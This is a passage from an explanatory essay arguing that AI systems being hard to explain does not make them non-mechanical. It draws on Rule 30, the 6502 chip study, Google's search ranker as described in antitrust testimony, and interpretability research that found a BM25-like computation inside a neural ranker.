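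Moore's theorem is about an outsider who cannot look inside the box, so it applies better to people who use a chatbot through a website than to the company that has its weights. All the candidates that the theorem leaves open are ordinary finite machines, so an outsider's failure to identify which one is in the box is no reason to think that the box contains something else.

### A rule that anyone can read

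A system can be hard to explain even when its whole mechanism is known. Rule 30, which Stephen Wolfram introduced in 1983, works on a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A table gives the value of each cell in the next row, based on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbors.

| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
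| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 00011110, is the number 30 in binary, which gives the rule its name. If the first row has a single 1 with zeros on both sides, the next five rows come out like this, leaving off the outer zeros:

```
Row 0            1
Row 1          1 1 1
Row 2        1 1 0 0 1
Row 3      1 1 0 1 1 1 1
Row 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
Row 5  1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
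```

The middle cell of row 2 is 0, for example, because the three cells above it are 1, 1 and 1. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Further down, it looks so irregular that Wolfram's software company used it to generate random numbers. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about the column, including whether it ever starts to repeat and whether there is a real shortcut for computing its nth entry.

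Every cause here is known. If somebody changes the middle cell of row 1 to 0, anyone with the table can work out that row 2 becomes 1 1 0 1 1. But the only obvious way to find out how the change affects the middle cell of row 1,000,000 is to fill in the rows. A person can therefore have a short, complete account of each step and still be unable to foresee the result of many steps. Rule 30 is much simpler than a neural network, so even a system with a simple rule can be opaque in this way.

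### Programs too large for one person

Long before today's chatbots, programmers complained that nobody understood the ordinary software they wrote. An essay in Eurozine collects their remarks. In 1987 Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, told a magazine that no individual could fully grasp any existing large system. His example was Globus, a program of about ten thousand lines that simulated the world economy. People had written all of its code, but Weizenbaum doubted that anyone could ever properly comprehend it. The essay gives figures of about ten million lines for the Firefox browser and roughly two billion for Google's code.

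Weizenbaum explained the problem in a 1976 book. Teams build such systems over many years, and most of the original programmers have moved on by the time the systems come into use. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the saying that a program "only does what its programmer told it to do" no longer holds when several people work on it, because there is no one programmer. The essay adds that even a simple program relies on other people's code, which is often longer than the program, and on chips that engineers have designed with software since the 1970s.

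A group can often understand what no individual can, and someone might use this to defend the second premise of the argument from opacity. One engineer knows how the browser draws text and another knows how it stores passwords. Weizenbaum's point about history weakens this defense, because some of the people who knew have left and may not have written everything down. Still, a newcomer can usually work out what one file of a browser does, since somebody wrote it for a reason, but has no such help with a file of weights. Ordinary software is therefore less opaque, or at least easier to investigate piece by piece. But if nobody can explain the whole of a program that people wrote line by line, and it is still a machine, then being a machine does not require that somebody can explain it.

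### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

Perhaps these cases are hard to explain only because nobody has enough data or the right tools. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on a machine that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip's silicon, traced its 3,510 transistors and the wires between them, and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

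Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, because the simulator ran too slowly for anyone to play. Then they applied standard neuroscience methods and compared the results with what electrical engineering students learn about how such a chip works. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic.

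The first test resembled studies of brain damage. The researchers disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

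A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might conclude that 186 transistors specialise in a single game. Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading". No transistor is devoted to a game such as *Donkey Kong*. Each does a small job, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting up and the others did not. The interventions revealed causal facts about the transistors, but not what they were for.

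They also counted how often each transistor switched on, as neuroscientists count a nerve cell's firing, and compared the counts with the brightness of the point the game had just drawn. The switching of a few transistors varied strongly with brightness. But the five they present have no direct connection with brightness, and the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

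Their other methods likewise produced real patterns that explained little:

- An algorithm sorted transistors from one region into types by their connections. Some of the groups made sense, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- Pairs of transistors showed little correlation. A model that treated 64 of them as independent nevertheless failed badly to predict how they behaved together.
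- Average activity in different regions had rhythms much like brain waves. In the chip these are by-products of the computation.
- Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic). In *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method that compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns found some that followed the chip's clock and one that followed the signal for reading and writing memory, but it did not reveal the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

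One reason for the failure is that the games differ largely in their code, which the chip only carries out. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) cites the study in discussing whether examining a processor is the best way to infer the processes that run on it. Jonas and Kording think researchers could have done better if they had controlled exactly which code was running when they disabled a transistor, or if they had known that processors contain adders and looked for them. They also used each method in a fairly simple way, and they warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains.

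The 6502 shows that little follows from investigators' failure to explain a device. The chip is deterministic, people designed all of it, and it divides into parts with separate jobs. Yet investigators with complete data and the power to change any transistor could not work out its organisation with these methods. The example does not directly refute the second premise, since the chip's designers understood it. But if that knowledge had been lost, the investigators could have truthfully reported that nobody could explain the chip, and it would still have worked the same way. People who study a trained network are in a similar position.

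### Is a network a white box?

Robin Hill, a computer scientist who also works in philosophy, denies that there is anything mysterious to explain. In *Communications of the ACM*, Hill responds to Matt Welsh's claim, published there in January 2023, that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work" by asking what understanding them would mean. People are puzzled when they look inside a network that has learned to recognise dogs in photographs and can't find parts that stand for a wet nose, ears or fur, but Hill asks why anyone expected to find them.

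People may be wrong even about how they themselves recognise dogs. They may rely on the tilt of the head or the way a dog walks, and mention the nose only when somebody asks. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, but we would not expect a network to have parts that correspond to these. Hill concludes that we know exactly how deep learning works. In Hill's view, it is a "white box" full of calculations that seems mysterious only when we try to force the results into our own concepts.

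This removes one bad reason for thinking that a network is strange. The lack of a "wet nose" neuron shows that the network's features don't match our vocabulary. It is no more evidence that causes are missing than the lack of a *Donkey Kong* transistor is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for looking inside networks, also gives Hill's view some support. It cites recent work suggesting that some meaningful internal computations may have no faithful description in natural language.

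An explanation does not have to use concepts that people already have. Chemists explained burning by oxygen, which nobody had heard of a century earlier. If a network uses a feature with no name, researchers could measure it, name it, describe it with a graph or an equation, and use it to predict what the network will do. Knowing that the network consists of arithmetic does not provide such a description.

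Hill notes that image recognition systems often pick up accidental links between the subject of a picture and its background. Suppose the dog classifier has learned to respond to grass. Its owner can read every weight and still be surprised when it fails on a photograph of a dog on a beach. Someone who had found the part that responds to grass could have predicted the failure. The owner didn't know a real fact about the classifier, even though that fact involved only a familiar concept, grass.

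Hill's argument therefore changes what we need to understand, from why the network lacks our features to whether any description of it, in any vocabulary, is both short and accurate enough to be useful.

### How much evidence opacity provides

A defender of the argument might give up the claim that opacity proves anything and say that it is still some evidence. After all, if a system ran on something other than physical causes, we would expect to have trouble explaining it. The defender is right about this. An observation supports a hypothesis whenever it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule gives the strength of the support:

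odds after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has counted the cases. Suppose that, before considering opacity, someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a system of this size is non-mechanical. Suppose also that all non-mechanical systems of this size would be opaque, as would 95% of ordinary machines. Out of 10,000 such systems, 100 would be non-mechanical, all of them opaque, and 9,900 would be ordinary machines, 9,405 of them opaque. Of the 9,505 opaque systems, 100 would therefore be non-mechanical, so learning that a system is opaque raises the probability that it is non-mechanical from 1% to about 1.05%.

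The increase is small because we would expect the observation either way. The ratio in Bayes's rule is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, which is the highest it can be if 95% of ordinary machines are opaque, because no probability exceeds 1. The defender could get from 1% to 50% only if no more than about 1% of ordinary machines of this size were opaque. That claim is a weaker form of the second premise, that somebody can explain any ordinary machine, and the history of large software makes it hard to believe.

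If a long, competent search failed to explain a system, that would be stronger evidence than opacity alone that the system is not mechanical, but only if the same search would probably have succeeded on an ordinary machine. In the 6502 experiments, researchers tried a set of methods on a machine whose workings anyone could check, and the methods failed. So when similar methods fail on a network, that is little evidence that the network is not mechanical.

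Opacity can be better evidence for a more modest claim, that a system is not decomposable. A machine whose parts have separate jobs can be described briefly, so we should expect decomposable machines to be opaque less often. To keep the figure of 95%, suppose, again only for illustration, that 900 of 1,000 ordinary machines of this size are not decomposable. Suppose also that all 900 are opaque, along with half of the 100 decomposable ones, for a total of 950. The ratio is now 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, so learning that a machine is opaque doubles the odds that it is not decomposable, from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. The probability rises only from 90% to about 95%, because it was already high.

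Opacity can be stronger evidence that a program is not decomposable among smaller programs, where opacity is less common. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 small programs are not decomposable and that 270 of these are opaque, compared with 210 of the 700 decomposable ones. Opacity is then three times as common among the programs that are not decomposable, and learning that a program is opaque raises the probability that it is not decomposable from 30% to about 56%. Even so, 210 of the 480 opaque programs do divide into separate parts, as the stripped payroll program might.

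## How search ranking went from written formulas to learned models

Google's search engine is a real system we can use to test the argument from opacity. Much of what the public knows about its move from written formulas to learned models comes from an antitrust case that the US government brought against Google in 2020. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023) records the October 2023 testimony of Pandu Nayak, Google's head of search quality, about Google's ranker, the part of a search engine that puts pages in order.

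### From a query to a list of results

Google keeps an index of hundreds of billions of pages that its programs have copied from the web. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists the pages on which each word occurs. Suppose that on a tiny web "turkey" occurs on pages 2, 5, 9 and 14, and "recipe" on pages 5, 7, 14 and 20. To answer the query "turkey recipe", the program goes down both lists and keeps the pages that are on both, 5 and 14. Google's real lists are too long to read to the end. Nayak explained in the District Court's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) that Google sorts them so that pages likely to be good come early, and the program stops when it has enough.

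A typical query matches millions of pages. Retrieval cuts these to tens of thousands, a quick round of scoring leaves several hundred, and a more careful round selects the ten or so the user sees.

The program scores pages using ranking signals, which are numbers it computes for a page, or for a page and a query together. Nayak told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that Google uses several hundred of them. The most basic come from the words on the page and where they occur, such as in the title. Others come from the links between pages, the user's location and the age of the page. How much age matters depends on the query, since a fan looking up a sports team wants a page from this morning, but a ten-year-old turkey recipe may be better than one published today.

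The program then combines each page's signals into one score and sorts the pages by score. Engineers can choose the signals, write the formulas that compute them and decide how much each one counts. They can also leave some or all of these choices to a training procedure.

### Two formulas that people wrote

Google's traditional ranking was in the style of BM25, according to notes of a call with Nayak that became a court exhibit, the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Stephen Robertson and colleagues in London developed BM25 in the 1990s for a search system called Okapi. It measures how well the words of a page match a query. For each word in the query, the program computes

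rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

and adds up the results. Here f is the number of times the word occurs on the page, L is the length of the page, and A is the average length of all the pages. Engineers choose the constants k and b, often 1.2 and 0.75.

The rarity term gives more weight to unusual words. A common version is ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million pages, a word found on 100 of them has a rarity of about 9.2, and one found on 100,000 has a rarity of about 2.2.

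The rest of the formula raises the score each time a word is repeated, but by less each time. On a page of average length, one occurrence multiplies the rarity by 1, two multiply it by 1.38 and ten by 1.96. The multiplier never exceeds 2.2, so a site owner gains little by repeating a word a hundred times. The term with L and A corrects for length, since a longer page tends to contain more occurrences of any given word. On a page twice the average length, one occurrence multiplies the rarity by only 0.71.

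Sergey Brin and Larry Page, Google's founders, published PageRank in 1998. It measures a page's importance by the links that point to it:

PageRank of a page = (1 − d) / N + d × the sum, over every page that links to it, of (that page's PageRank ÷ the number of links on that page)

N is again the number of pages, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A page's PageRank is the share of time that a person moving around the web at random would spend there in the long run. At each step, this person follows a random link on the current page with probability d, and otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole web. The first term comes from the random jumps and the second from the links, with each page's PageRank split equally among the pages it links to.

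Suppose there are only three pages. X links to Y and Z, Y links to Z, and Z links to X. The definition is circular because each page's value depends on the values of others. A program can still find the values by starting all three at one third and applying the formula repeatedly until they settle, at about 0.39 for X, 0.21 for Y and 0.40 for Z. X and Y have one incoming link each, but X's value is much higher because its link comes from Z, which has a high value and links only to X.

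Anyone who knows these formulas can explain why a page scored well and roughly how its score would change if it doubled in length or lost a link. With PageRank, this is easier for three pages than for billions, where a new link can slightly alter the values of pages many clicks away. Google still uses PageRank. The District Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in which Judge Amit Mehta decided what Google must do after losing the case, describes it as one of the inputs to Google's measure of page quality.

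### Learning the weights from people's preferences

Suppose an engineer combines a text signal such as BM25 with a link signal such as PageRank, both rescaled to run from 0 to 5, by this rule:

score = 2 × text match + 1 × links

Page A has a text match of 3 and a link value of 1, so it scores 7. Page B has a text match of 1 and a link value of 4, so it scores 6. The program puts A first, but the people the company pays to rate search results prefer B. The engineer could try other weights by hand until B came first, but with hundreds of signals and thousands of rated queries this becomes slow, because a change that fixes the order of one pair of pages may put another pair in the wrong order.

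Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft published an automatic method, RankNet, in 2005. They used it to train a neural network, but it works equally well on a formula with two weights. RankNet turns the gap between two scores into a probability that B should come before A:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(score of A − score of B))

With scores of 7 and 6, the probability is about 0.27. The raters' preference means that it should be close to 1, so the training program adjusts each weight to raise it:

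new weight = old weight + learning rate × (1 − probability) × (B's signal − A's signal)

At a learning rate of 0.1, the text weight becomes 2 + 0.1 × 0.73 × (1 − 3), or about 1.85. The link weight becomes 1 + 0.1 × 0.73 × (4 − 1), or about 1.22. A is still slightly ahead, so the program repeats the step. The scores in this table use the weights before rounding.

| | Text weight | Link weight | Score of A | Score of B |
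|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's weights | 2.00 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| After one step | 1.85 | 1.22 | 6.78 | 6.73 |
| After two steps | 1.75 | 1.37 | 6.63 | 7.24 |

B now comes first. The ranker still multiplies two signals by two weights, adds the products and sorts the results. If the engineer had guessed 1.75 and 1.37 and typed them in, the program would run exactly the same instructions, and the only difference would be where the weights came from.

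The result is also still easy to explain. A leads by 3.50 points on text match, B leads by 4.12 on links, and so B wins by 0.62. After millions of training pairs, the only full explanation of why the link weight is 1.37 and not 1.30 would be the whole history of the training, but nobody needs that history to predict what happens if A gains a link. Nayak told the District Court that before 2015 his team at Google sometimes let a program learn a few of the numbers in its formulas, and that the systems stayed understandable.

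### Why the short reason disappears

In a weighted sum, an extra link adds the same amount to every page's score, but an engineer may want links to count for a lot when the text matches well and for little when it doesn't. Microsoft researchers addressed this limitation, and a weakness in RankNet, with a method called LambdaMART.

RankNet weights a mistake at the bottom of the list the same as one at the top, where most people look. A common measure of quality divides the value of each result by the base-2 logarithm of its position plus one. A page worth 1 point therefore counts for 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.30 in ninth and 0.29 in tenth. Moving it from second to first adds 0.37, about thirty times as much as moving it from tenth to ninth. LambdaMART multiplies RankNet's correction for each pair by how much swapping the two pages would change this measure.

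LambdaMART also replaces the weights with decision trees. A tree is a series of tests that ends in a number to add to the page's score. A very small tree might add 0.1 if the link value is 2 or less. If the link value is above 2, it might add 0.5 when the text match is also above 2 and subtract 0.2 when it is not. Extra links can then raise the score of a page with a good text match by 0.4 and lower the score of a page with a poor one by 0.3. Engineers call these boosted trees because the training program builds them one after another, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

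Anybody can follow one such tree. But a ranker might have 1,000 trees, each with seven tests arranged in three levels. Every page goes through three tests in each tree, or 3,000 in total, and collects a small number from each tree. An engineer can print all the tests and numbers for pages A and B. The printout correctly accounts for the order of the pages, but a person couldn't sum it up in a sentence, and a small change in one signal may alter the results of many tests at once. Boosted trees are ordinary software, so a ranker can be too complex to explain briefly even without a neural network.

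The signals in a neural ranker may no longer have names. According to the US Department of Justice notes, Google's RankEmbed turns the query and each page into lists of numbers, multiplies the two lists position by position, and adds the products. For example, with lists of only two numbers, a query of (0.6, 0.8) and a page of (0.5, 0.5) give a score of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. This is the same kind of sum as 2 × text match + 1 × links. An engineer can report that the second position contributed 0.4, but nobody chose what that position stands for, and there may be no word for it. The network that produces the lists may also have many layers. Researchers can sometimes identify what a neural ranker is computing, and they later found a computation much like BM25 inside one.

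### What Google added

For about Nayak's first decade in Google Search, from 2004 to 2014, his team used little machine learning. He told the District Court that this was a "deeply philosophical position". The engineers wanted to understand their systems in detail because the systems "reliably" went wrong and someone then had to find out why.

That changed in 2015 with RankBrain, a neural network that scores how relevant a page is to a query. The network receives each word as a list of perhaps 128 or 256 numbers, and training gives words with related meanings similar lists. "Porpoise" ends up near "dolphin" and far from "Paris". If RankBrain has learned that a page suits one query, it will tend to give the page a similar score when one word of the query is replaced with a synonym. Nayak called RankBrain the biggest single improvement to search quality that he could remember.

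RankBrain ignored word order, so it treated "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. DeepRank, which Google built on a transformer called BERT and was using by 2019, takes word order into account. Before DeepRank, the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy" returned a page about filling prescriptions. Afterwards, it returned one about whether a friend or relative may collect a prescription. MUM followed in 2021, with about a thousand times as many weights as BERT.

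These networks supplemented the older ranker. In the system that Nayak described in 2023, the hand-built parts retrieved most of the pages and did the first rounds of scoring. RankBrain then adjusted the scores of only the top 20 or 30 pages, partly because running it on hundreds took too much computing power. Unlike RankBrain, RankEmbed also retrieved some pages that the word lists had missed.

### Why Google kept its hand-built signals

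Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer who worked on several of the main signals, described them in a call with Google's lawyers and an expert witness. According to the notes, which became another exhibit (US Department of Justice, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim*, 2025), almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank is "hand-crafted", so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix".

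Engineers make most hand-crafted signals by taking data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels and fitting a curve to it by regression, a statistical method that finds the numbers giving the closest fit. By a strict definition, many of these signals are therefore partly learned. They differ from fully learned models because an engineer chose what each signal measures and can look at its curve and move a threshold.

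The US Department of Justice notes of the call with Nayak describe one repair. One signal judged a page partly by how many other pages linked to it. Advertisers took advantage of this by building content farms, huge sites of useless articles that attracted searchers and showed them ads. Kim recalled that the farms paid students 50 cents an article. Because the engineers knew what the link signal measured, they could see how the farms were exploiting it, and they developed new signals for page quality.

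Kim contrasted Google with Microsoft, whose search engine Bing relied more on machine learning and was, he thought, harder to fix as a result. He worked for Google, which was trying to persuade the court that its signals were the product of years of skilled engineering and that rivals should not receive them. Both the contrast with Bing and the emphasis on craftsmanship supported that argument.

However, older evidence suggests the same thing. A 2019 Google presentation, made before the government sued, said the company was not turning ranking over entirely to deep learning (neural networks with many layers) because it was "Still a black box, various protections to limit model". When a government lawyer showed Nayak the slide, he told the District Court that handing everything to such a system would make it "very hard to control". He was confident that DeepRank had learned something about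 language and something about the world, but said he would be "hard-pressed" to state crisply what.

Besides being harder to understand, neural networks cost more to run, and some older parts of the ranking system do a job that networks of the time did badly. Navboost, for example, records which results people clicked on for each query over the past 13 months. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that it is not a machine-learning system and that "you can think of it as just a giant table" (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*). He also wrote in an email that deep learning might not quickly take over judging relevance, because Google relied on such memorised records, which were "much larger than any current ML model" (quoted in Search Engine Land, *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*).

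Google's engineers have also tried to make the networks easier to inspect. According to Kim's notes, a system called eDeepRank tries to break DeepRank's output into components that people can understand, though he did not know its details. According to Nayak's notes, engineers had some success dividing DeepRank's signals into ones that resembled the traditional signals, and they got better results than before by using both kinds together.

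By September 2025, according to the District Court's opinion, Google's signals ranged from simple counts of clicks to deep-learning models. The opinion compares a top-level signal to the capstone of a pyramid, with layers of simpler signals underneath. Google combines these top-level signals, some of them neural, into a page's final score. The mix of simple and learned signals may have changed since then. Nayak said in January 2025 that Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with a larger role for large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. As of October 2026, the 2025 court records seem to be the most detailed recent account of the ranker from the people who build it.

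If it takes effect, the judge's order in the case will also make Google's search engine a little less opaque to its rivals without changing how it runs. It requires Google to give qualified competitors some data about the pages in its index, including a score for spam, but not its ranking models or its signals for quality and popularity. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) entered its final judgment that December. In its appeal filings, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* summarises, Google objects that the data would help spammers work out some of its methods.

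### Do the engineers understand their own ranker?

Two statements from Google employees seem to contradict each other. In the first, Paul Haahr, a senior ranking engineer, told a conference that Google does not fully understand RankBrain, according to a reporter who was there, in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Engineer Cites Complexities Around AI Algorithms Explaining Themselves* (2017). This is one listener's recollection, but it fits what Nayak later said under oath about DeepRank.

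John Mueller, who answers website owners' questions for Google, denied a claim on Twitter that Google's engineers don't "know the exact composition of their highly complex algorithm", according to Search Engine Roundtable. The same report quotes the journalist Danny Sullivan, who wrote that Google's engineers had told him they didn't really understand how RankBrain works.

Haahr and Mueller can both be right, because knowing what a ranker is made of is different from knowing how one of its components works. The US Department of Justice notes describe an internal tool that shows the difference. Nayak typed "james allan umass" into Google and opened a window that listed the ten results with their total scores and their scores on every top-level signal. The tool can also compare any two results signal by signal.

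Suppose that page C gets 5 points for text, 1 for links and 0.5 from a neural network, for a total of 6.5. Page D gets 3, 2 and 2.5, for a total of 7.5. An engineer can see that D is ahead because of the network. Removing the network's points confirms this, since C then leads by 6 to 5. This explains the order, and it meets the test of predicting what a change would do. But the tool does not break down the network's score, so it cannot show why the network gave D 2.5 points. Mueller's denial makes sense as a claim about the totals and their parts, and Haahr's remark makes sense as a claim about what happens inside one part.

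The tool also casts doubt on a stronger claim in Search Engine Land's *How Google Search ranking works*, that even Google's ranking employees say they can no longer explain why a page comes first or second. They can often explain it down to the level of the signals. However, the same article quotes a leaked internal guide to Twiddlers, small add-on programs that reorder results after the main scoring. Many apply rules that a person could state in a line, such as a limit on the number of blog pages. Yet the guide tells readers that they don't understand how Twiddlers work and adds, "We're not sure that we do either." This may be partly a joke, but the article says that there are hundreds of Twiddlers and that each runs without information about what the others are doing, so their combined effect may well be hard to predict. Weizenbaum made the same complaint about large programs decades before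 RankBrain.

### What the case proves, and for which systems

Google's ranker, like the stripped payroll program, became harder to explain but remained a machine. At every stage it was a program that computed scores from a query, a set of pages and stored numbers, and then sorted the scores. The hardware changed somewhat, since Google designed chips called TPUs for machine learning, but these are still computer chips. Neural networks need a lot of multiplying and adding, which TPUs do more efficiently than general-purpose processors.

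The mechanism of ranking changed, as well as people's understanding of it. Navboost's table resembles the exclusive-or device that stores its answers in memory, because changing the entry for one query and one page leaves the other entries alone. Changing a single weight in RankBrain could shift the scores of many pages for many queries. This difference in causal structure is probably part of the reason RankBrain is harder to explain. Both systems are still mechanical, and Google runs them side by side in one program.

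The evidence doesn't show how much of the growth in opacity came from learning. Over the same years, Google added signals, indexes and Twiddlers, which would have made its ranker harder to understand even if engineers had written every line.

Search is a weaker guide to chatbots in one important respect, because a ranker only puts existing pages in order. Ten pages can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a person can check whether any given order puts the best page near the top. A language model that chooses each of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible outputs, and it may write something nobody has written before. Google can test a change to its ranker on a fixed set of about 15,000 queries with rated results, and it can limit a network to reordering the top 20 or 30 pages. Chatbot makers have no equally simple way to list the possible mistakes or limit their effects.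 Chatbots are therefore harder to predict and control, but a larger range of outputs does not by itself imply that the outputs have a different kind of cause, since even a simple program that prints random letters has an enormous range.

Search is also not an independent comparison, because DeepRank is a neural network of the same family as ChatGPT. Anyone who doubts that large networks are ordinary machines will have the same doubt about DeepRank, and answering that it must be ordinary because it is part of a search engine would be circular. Rankers without neural networks are better evidence. A thousand boosted trees produce an order that nobody can explain briefly, yet they only compare and add numbers, so they are another counterexample to the second premise. A defender of the premise could still propose a narrower rule for large neural networks alone, but would then need evidence from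 inside those networks that they work differently.

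## What researchers found inside learned systems

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithm that a trained neural network carries out by examining and changing its internal parts. So far they have explained only a small share of what networks do, but in the best-studied cases they have found parts with recognisable jobs. If nobody could explain large networks because they worked differently from ordinary machines, researchers should have found no mechanism in them, or at least no parts whose effects they could predict.

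Their experiments can show whether a network has parts, larger than single weights, whose functions a person can state. Describing those parts would give the intermediate account that Trott says is mostly missing. The experiments don't test whether physical causes alone produce a network's output, since each one is a program run on ordinary chips.

### Changing a part and watching the output

Most of this work is on transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of its input and passes the lists through a series of layers. In a typical layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and each head computes how much weight to give each token it draws on. Groups of neurons called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) then process each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list, so later components can still use what earlier ones put there.

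The basic technique is patching. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect and store the internal numbers from each run. Then they run it on the first input again, but replace one component's output with its stored output from the second run. Suppose a search ranker gives a page a score of 2.0, and 3.0 when the page contains one more occurrence of a query word. If replacing one attention head's output raises the score to 2.6, that head produces much of the effect of the extra word. If the score stays at 2.0 when they replace a different head's output, that head produces none of the effect, at least by itself.

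A component can affect the output directly or through later components. To separate these routes, researchers change the component's output, let the change reach only one later component, and hold everything else at its original value. They can trace a path to the input by repeating this from the output backwards. They can also ablate a component, which means removing its contribution by replacing its output with its average over many inputs.

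These are interventions in Woodward's sense. Researchers can carry them out more cleanly on a network than on a brain because they can set any number exactly and repeat the run. But Jonas and Kording could do the same with the 6502 chip, and switching off transistors still misled them. Patching avoids part of that problem because the two inputs differ in a known way. Researchers learn more from finding a component that responds to an extra query word than from finding a transistor that *Donkey Kong* happens to need.

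### A search ranker that rediscovered an old formula

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, applied patching to ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, a neural search ranker related to BERT, the network on which Google built DeepRank. The ranker takes a query and a document together and produces one relevance score. It learned to do this from MS MARCO, a large collection of web-search queries and passages, and nobody wrote BM25 into it.

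The researchers started from 10,000 pairs of queries and documents and altered the documents in four ways:

- They repeated a query word, so that "Quebec is a small city in Canada" gained an extra "Quebec".
- They added a related word, such as "Toronto".
- They wrote sentences that began with a pronoun and put the query word back in one sentence at a time, to see what each further occurrence added.
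- They made the document longer with sentences about something else.

Thirteen attention heads in the early and middle layers match words. From each query word, they give the most weight to the same word in the document and some weight to words with similar meanings. Adding up these weights over the document gives a rough count of matches, which corresponds to BM25's count of occurrences. When the researchers ablated the thirteen heads, the average score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. The first occurrence of a word raised the weights sharply and later ones raised them much less, as in BM25.

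The evidence about document length is muddled. Lu and colleagues first state that the heads give less weight to matches as irrelevant sentences are added, as BM25 would. In an appendix, however, they report that the weights for all query words rose while the relevance score fell. They suggest that the heads mix several signals and that the network separates them later, but the study does not establish which part of the network lowers the score.

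BM25 also gives more weight to rare words. The network first looks up each token in a table that holds a list of numbers for each of about 30,500 tokens. The researchers used a standard method for finding the strongest pattern in a table to extract one number per token. These numbers had a correlation of −0.71 with the tokens' rarity in the training data (1 or −1 is a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 is none).

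A correlation does not show that the network uses the numbers, so the researchers edited them. For the query "computer science department number", they compared a document that repeated "computer" with one that repeated "science". When they changed the number for "computer" to represent a rarer word, the first document's score rose more than the second's. Changing it the other way had the opposite effect, apart from slight reversals at some settings.

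Two heads in later layers pass information about matches from the rarer query words to the other query words. Four heads near the end then collect the matches for the final score, dividing the query words among themselves by rarity. An earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), reports a correlation of 0.88 between a query word's rarity and the weight one of these heads gives it.

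To test whether they had understood the whole path, Lu and colleagues wrote it as a formula. For each query word, the formula multiplies the rarity number, the matching score and the product of the two each by a constant, then adds everything up. They fitted the constants on 80% of the data, using short queries, and predicted the network's scores on the rest.

| Formula compared with the network's scores | First dataset | Twelve other datasets (median) |
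|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed formula | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| BM25 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Formula with random ingredients | not reported | 0.00 |

A correlation of 0.82 means that the formula accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the scores, since 0.82 squared is 0.67. On the other twelve datasets, the researchers fitted new constants for each length of query, so that result supports the ingredients more than any fixed formula. Although the formula describes the network better than plain BM25 does, it ranked documents somewhat worse than the network did on these datasets, while BM25 did about as well as the network.

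The network does at least two things that BM25 does not. It scores a page about Toronto as partly relevant to a query about Quebec, and it adjusts how much one query word counts based on another.

Lu and colleagues also used their findings to change the network's behaviour deliberately. They collected 17,537 cases in which inserting an obscene word into a document had raised its score significantly. They then edited the rarity numbers of those words, which moved the version with the obscene word below the clean one in 80% of the cases and reduced the quality of the ranking by only 1.4%. Because they had correctly predicted the effect of changing this part of the network, they had a real but incomplete explanation of it.

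The researchers studied one network and traced its attention heads but not its MLPs. They compared the network with BM25 because BM25 is well known, and they acknowledge that other old formulas that count matching words might also describe the network.

Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024), in *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, examined a second ranker, TCT-ColBERT, which turns the query and the document into separate lists of numbers, much as Google's RankEmbed does. They found a mathematical operation that removes one kind of information from the lists, applied it layer by layer, and measured how much worse the search results became. Information about BM25 scores, names, the type of question and the importance of words mattered to the results. Removing information about similarity of meaning had no substantial effect, although matching by meaning was a main part of what Lu and colleagues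 found. The two studies used different networks and methods, so their results do not contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to assume that all neural rankers work alike.

### Addition on a clock face

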